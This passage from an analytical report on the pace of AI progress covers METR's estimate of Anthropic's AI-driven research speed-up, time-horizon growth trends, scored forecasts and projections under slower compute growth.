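| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
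| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The apparent pace of progress also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

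The assessment tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, along with the analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence that progress has sped up, but they mostly have to take the 80% figure on trust.

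METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides a more direct measurement, though on a much narrower question. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

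The pilot compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. That has become difficult to measure. In an earlier trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that a follow-up gave unreliable results, largely because many developers were no longer willing to risk being assigned to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away. The pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone a model. But its task, making a program run faster, has a clear score, which suits AI better than deciding what to research.

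### What would offset slower growth in compute

A rough calculation shows how much faster research would have to become. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by training efficiency. The table starts with compute for the largest training runs growing fivefold a year and efficiency growing threefold. It then uses Nesov's estimate that compute will grow only 1.4-fold a year once spending levels off.

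| Growth in compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.2 times | 3.2 years |
| 1.4 times | 9 times | 12.6 times | 1.8 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 6.2 years |

With no change in the pace of research, progress would run at about half its earlier speed. If AI let researchers fit two years of efficiency gains into one, efficiency would rise ninefold a year and almost make up for the lost compute. The last row shows what could happen if efficiency gains depend on scale and slow along with compute.

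The assessment at Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the research pace is plausible. Even the lower estimate, that overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, would require efficiency to grow about twice as fast as before if better methods caused all of the acceleration. This assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that compute and efficiency had been growing at the rates in the first row.

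Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the overall pace of progress. If half of past progress came from methods and half from training compute, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Given the uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement in methods without more compute takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that AI may now be making each researcher about ten times as productive.

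Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate. But people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence, and her figure depends on a series of uncertain assumptions. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

### Why experiments may hold research back

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, because otherwise their extra ideas would sit untested. This is a separate quantity from the training compute that METR's evaluators ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

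**progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45**

A company needs about 7.4 times as much labour to triple the pace with the same compute, but only three times as much if it also triples the compute. A modest contribution from AI could therefore explain the same acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if compute for experiments grew in proportion to AI's help.

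That would weaken the case for expecting AI to make up for scarce hardware. If Anthropic sped up partly by running more experiments, it can't count on the same acceleration when compute is growing slowly. By the same formula, ten times as much labour with no more compute would make progress 3.5 times as fast. Even that may be too high, because the formula sets no limit on how far labour can replace compute, and in practice researchers can't learn much from ideas they can't test.

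Small experiments don't fully solve the problem either. In Davidson's example of a sparse design, a test at 10²⁰ FLOP would show a gain of only 10%, and a researcher might reasonably discard the idea. The researcher would need a run 100,000 times as large to find that the design can give a fourfold gain.

AI might reduce the number of experiments needed by predicting which ideas are worth testing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A company that used such predictions to test only the better half of its ideas would need half the compute. But Chan and colleagues also say that compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow progress, and that little can be learned from current data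 about how much automation speeds up research in practice.

In September 2026, OpenAI similarly said it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its research activity, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. It reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. People at the company still decide which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

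A self-sustaining acceleration would require efficiency to grow faster than the research effort behind it. Davidson describes a common test, which divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. In simple models where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement helps produce the next one faster if the ratio is above 1, and the acceleration fades if it is below 1. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Public evidence can't establish that the ratio is above 1, because companies don't publish comparable figures for efficiency or the compute they use for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of how much research AI does and how companies divide their compute, which would fill part of that gap.

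## Has progress slowed so far?

Sceptics have been forecasting a slowdown since at least 2022, so there are now several years of results to compare with their forecasts. On tasks that a program can score, progress seems to have sped up around 2024 and hasn't clearly slowed since. Researchers have much less data on work that calls for judgement, where progress may well be slower.

### How fast time horizons are growing

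METR's time horizons are the best-known record of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, estimated that the best models' 50% time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
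|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, for models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figures are from METR, and the November one is from Faisal's account of METR's latest update. The rise from 2.9 to 3.6 months per doubling in the last two rows does not necessarily show a slowdown, because changing the tasks can produce a difference of that size with no change in the models. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days, also about 3.6 months. The January tasks made growth look faster because they lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for recent models.

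The change since the first estimate is too large to explain this way. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. If that had doubled every seven months, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for that month was about a working week, nearly nine times as long.

Errors in the human times also matter less for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. He couldn't test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

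METR also considered whether horizons follow an S-shaped curve that will level off, but rejected that curve as a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. However, the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good exponential fit is little evidence of when growth will end.

### A test for acceleration

Epoch AI tested whether progress had changed pace by checking which trend would have predicted later models best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

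- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early models only, compared its predictions with the scores over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

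On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The best predictor used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

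Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, where work can be checked automatically and so suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

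This analysis dates from April 2026. METR later found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which would be a second acceleration after the one in 2024.

### Scoring the predictions

Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is hard to judge because he gave no date or test. As a forecast of what models would be able to do, it was badly wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time) grew about 200-fold. His complaint that models are unreliable has held up better, since they still invent facts.

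In METR's tests, horizons grew about elevenfold between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 57 minutes. The idea of a wall spread during this period, in late 2024, when press reports suggested that scaling had stalled. Marcus quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities".

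The reports were closer to the truth about pretraining. If gw's account is right, OpenAI did fail to scale it up for two years. That winter, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also acknowledged the debate about a wall, but he named longer reasoning as the next thing to scale, and the next gains did come from there.

Some forecasts were too optimistic. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. At that point, the best agent could complete only a few per cent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to an acceptable standard. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. But he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. GPT-5's horizon was then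 a little over two hours, and models passed eight hours about six months later.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case the faster recent trend continued. In March, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

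A working week is about 40 hours, so November's result is at the top of her January range and well short of her upward correction in March, which now looks too high. The comparison is rough because METR measured the November figure on new tasks. Cotra also doubts that the measure means much for tasks that take several weeks, because people usually split such projects into shorter pieces and share them out.

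Toby Ord wrote in February 2026 that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year", though not necessarily much. He thought companies could increase reinforcement learning only about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining. The main tests show no slowdown so far in 2026. But he had also said time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, which METR's chart doesn't count as a cost. His main forecast was for 2027 onwards, so it is too early to judge.

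These are well-known examples, and one could easily choose others that favour either side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts, including those from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events).

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
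|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd's forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon (most of the panel) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
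| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two rows were higher than most people's but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

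Todd argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious. But he also lists his own wrong predictions, and the errors in the table are too large to depend much on who scored them. Most of the errors concern mathematics and programming, where Epoch AI found acceleration. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

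### Where progress looks slower

Sceptics can point out that most of this record comes from work that a program can check. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that agents' reliability rose much less than their accuracy over two years of releases. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 3 hours by April 2026, though METR changed its tasks in between. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can succeed on longer tasks four times in five and still be bad at predicting which attempt will fail.

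Measurements of AI judgement cover a very short period. METR's grades for designing evaluations improved over the past year, but two data points can't establish a rate. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to establish. The lack of a measured trend is therefore weak evidence of slow progress and no evidence of fast progress.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most direct case that progress on real work is slower. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The AI 2027 scenario, which describes a very rapid takeoff, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those he estimated for OpenAI and Google.

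Todd, however, counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts and reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. The two verdicts differ mainly because Todd's figure covers the whole scenario, while Naam looks only at the length of real research tasks. The scenario also covers revenue, for example, and in September 2026 the leading AI company was earning far more than it had predicted. Task length is more relevant to whether an agent can work unsupervised.

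Naam's growth estimate covers only four months. As agents improve, staff will probably give them harder jobs, so the success rate can stay level while the agents get better. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to test each new model on the same sample of old requests. Until it does, Naam's data is better evidence of how far agents lag on real work than of how fast they are improving.

### Progress has no agreed unit

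To say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, we have to compare the sizes of different improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI lets us do this. A rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature as a rise from 20 to 21, but nobody has shown that an extra hour of time horizon, or an extra point on a benchmark, always represents the same gain in ability.

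METR's data shows how much the choice of scale matters. The table gives each model's 50% horizon and its gain over the model in the row above, in minutes and in doublings.

| Model | 50% horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 56 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 154 | 1.8 |
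| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 293 minutes | 79 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is by far the largest. It exceeds all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd for a minor update. But the same step is less than a third of the one from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when measured in doublings. Both columns are calculated correctly, so which improvement is bigger depends on the unit.

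Lewis thinks doublings of the time horizon may be closer to what we mean by ability than hours are. The time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder, so a modest gain in skill can let someone finish a much longer task. He found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to passing about 6% more of METR's tasks. Progress that looks exponential in hours can therefore look fairly steady when plotted as the share of tasks passed.

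The objection also applies to the acceleration of 2024. METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and a long task resembles a chain of short steps. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake triples, from 12% to 36%. Models moved from the short set to the long one around 2024, so even steady improvement on individual steps would have looked like a sudden acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index could have the same problem, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do.

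This would also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no change. Epoch AI's explanation, that companies trained their models on other kinds of work, fits that result equally well. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive. Even if he is right about 2024, that wouldn't show that progress has slowed since, because models have been working through the longer tasks the whole time.

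Some conclusions hold on any scale that ranks models in the right order, even if each extra hour or percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Newer models complete tasks that no earlier model could, which is enough to reject the claim that progress had stopped by 2022 or 2024. Predictions that a model would reach a particular score by a particular date can also be checked, and those by Cotra and most of Todd's forecasters were too low.

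A buyer can also still decide whether to check an agent's work, because that decision depends on whether the agent's error rate on the job is below a fixed limit. METR's pilot experiment also used a natural unit, the working hours that a newer model saves. Claims such as "progress has doubled in speed" are much less secure, including METR's estimate for Anthropic, which relies mainly on a capabilities index.

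The choice of scale can also affect a forecast's accuracy. Todd says he made some of his early errors by treating a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to one from 2% to 4%. It would have been better to compare the rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can test a scale by checking its predictions against later results, but a scale that predicts benchmark scores well still may not measure how useful a system is in an office.

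### Forecasts if compute slows down

The past record comes from years when compute grew very fast. Whitfill and colleagues found that compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. Nesov forecasts that growth in training compute will fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year after about 2027–2029. If horizons keep growing in proportion to compute, they would then take about 26 months to double instead of seven.

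The table applies this to three goals, assuming the slowdown starts in January 2029. The goals for METR's tasks start from a 50% horizon of a working week in November 2026. The goals for real research tasks start from Naam's estimate of an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI.

| Goal | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if compute slows from 2029 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day of real research, 80% of the time | late 2029 | late 2031 | 2 years |
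| A working year on METR's tasks, 50% of the time | early 2030 | mid-2033 | 3 years |
| A working week of real research, 80% of the time | early 2031 | late 2036 | 6 years |

The delay is longest for the most distant goal because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. If horizons instead keep doubling every 3.6 months, models reach all three goals by about the start of 2029, and slower compute growth hardly delays them. So a forecast for real work depends at least as much on the current growth rate of horizons as on compute growth, and nobody has measured the current rate well.

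The assumption that horizons grow in proportion to compute may be too pessimistic. Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, much faster than training compute, so better methods must explain much of the difference. But some of those gains came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level, which companies can't repeat.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expects AI to take over most of the research before compute growth slows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

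They revised their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they think implies that progress in AI is already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Their forecast assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow development, and it rests on an estimate whose most informative evidence Anthropic redacted. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. If they are right, a shortage of compute in 2029 will come too late to prevent the change they predict. If AI still can't direct research by then, slower growth in compute could delay that ability by years.
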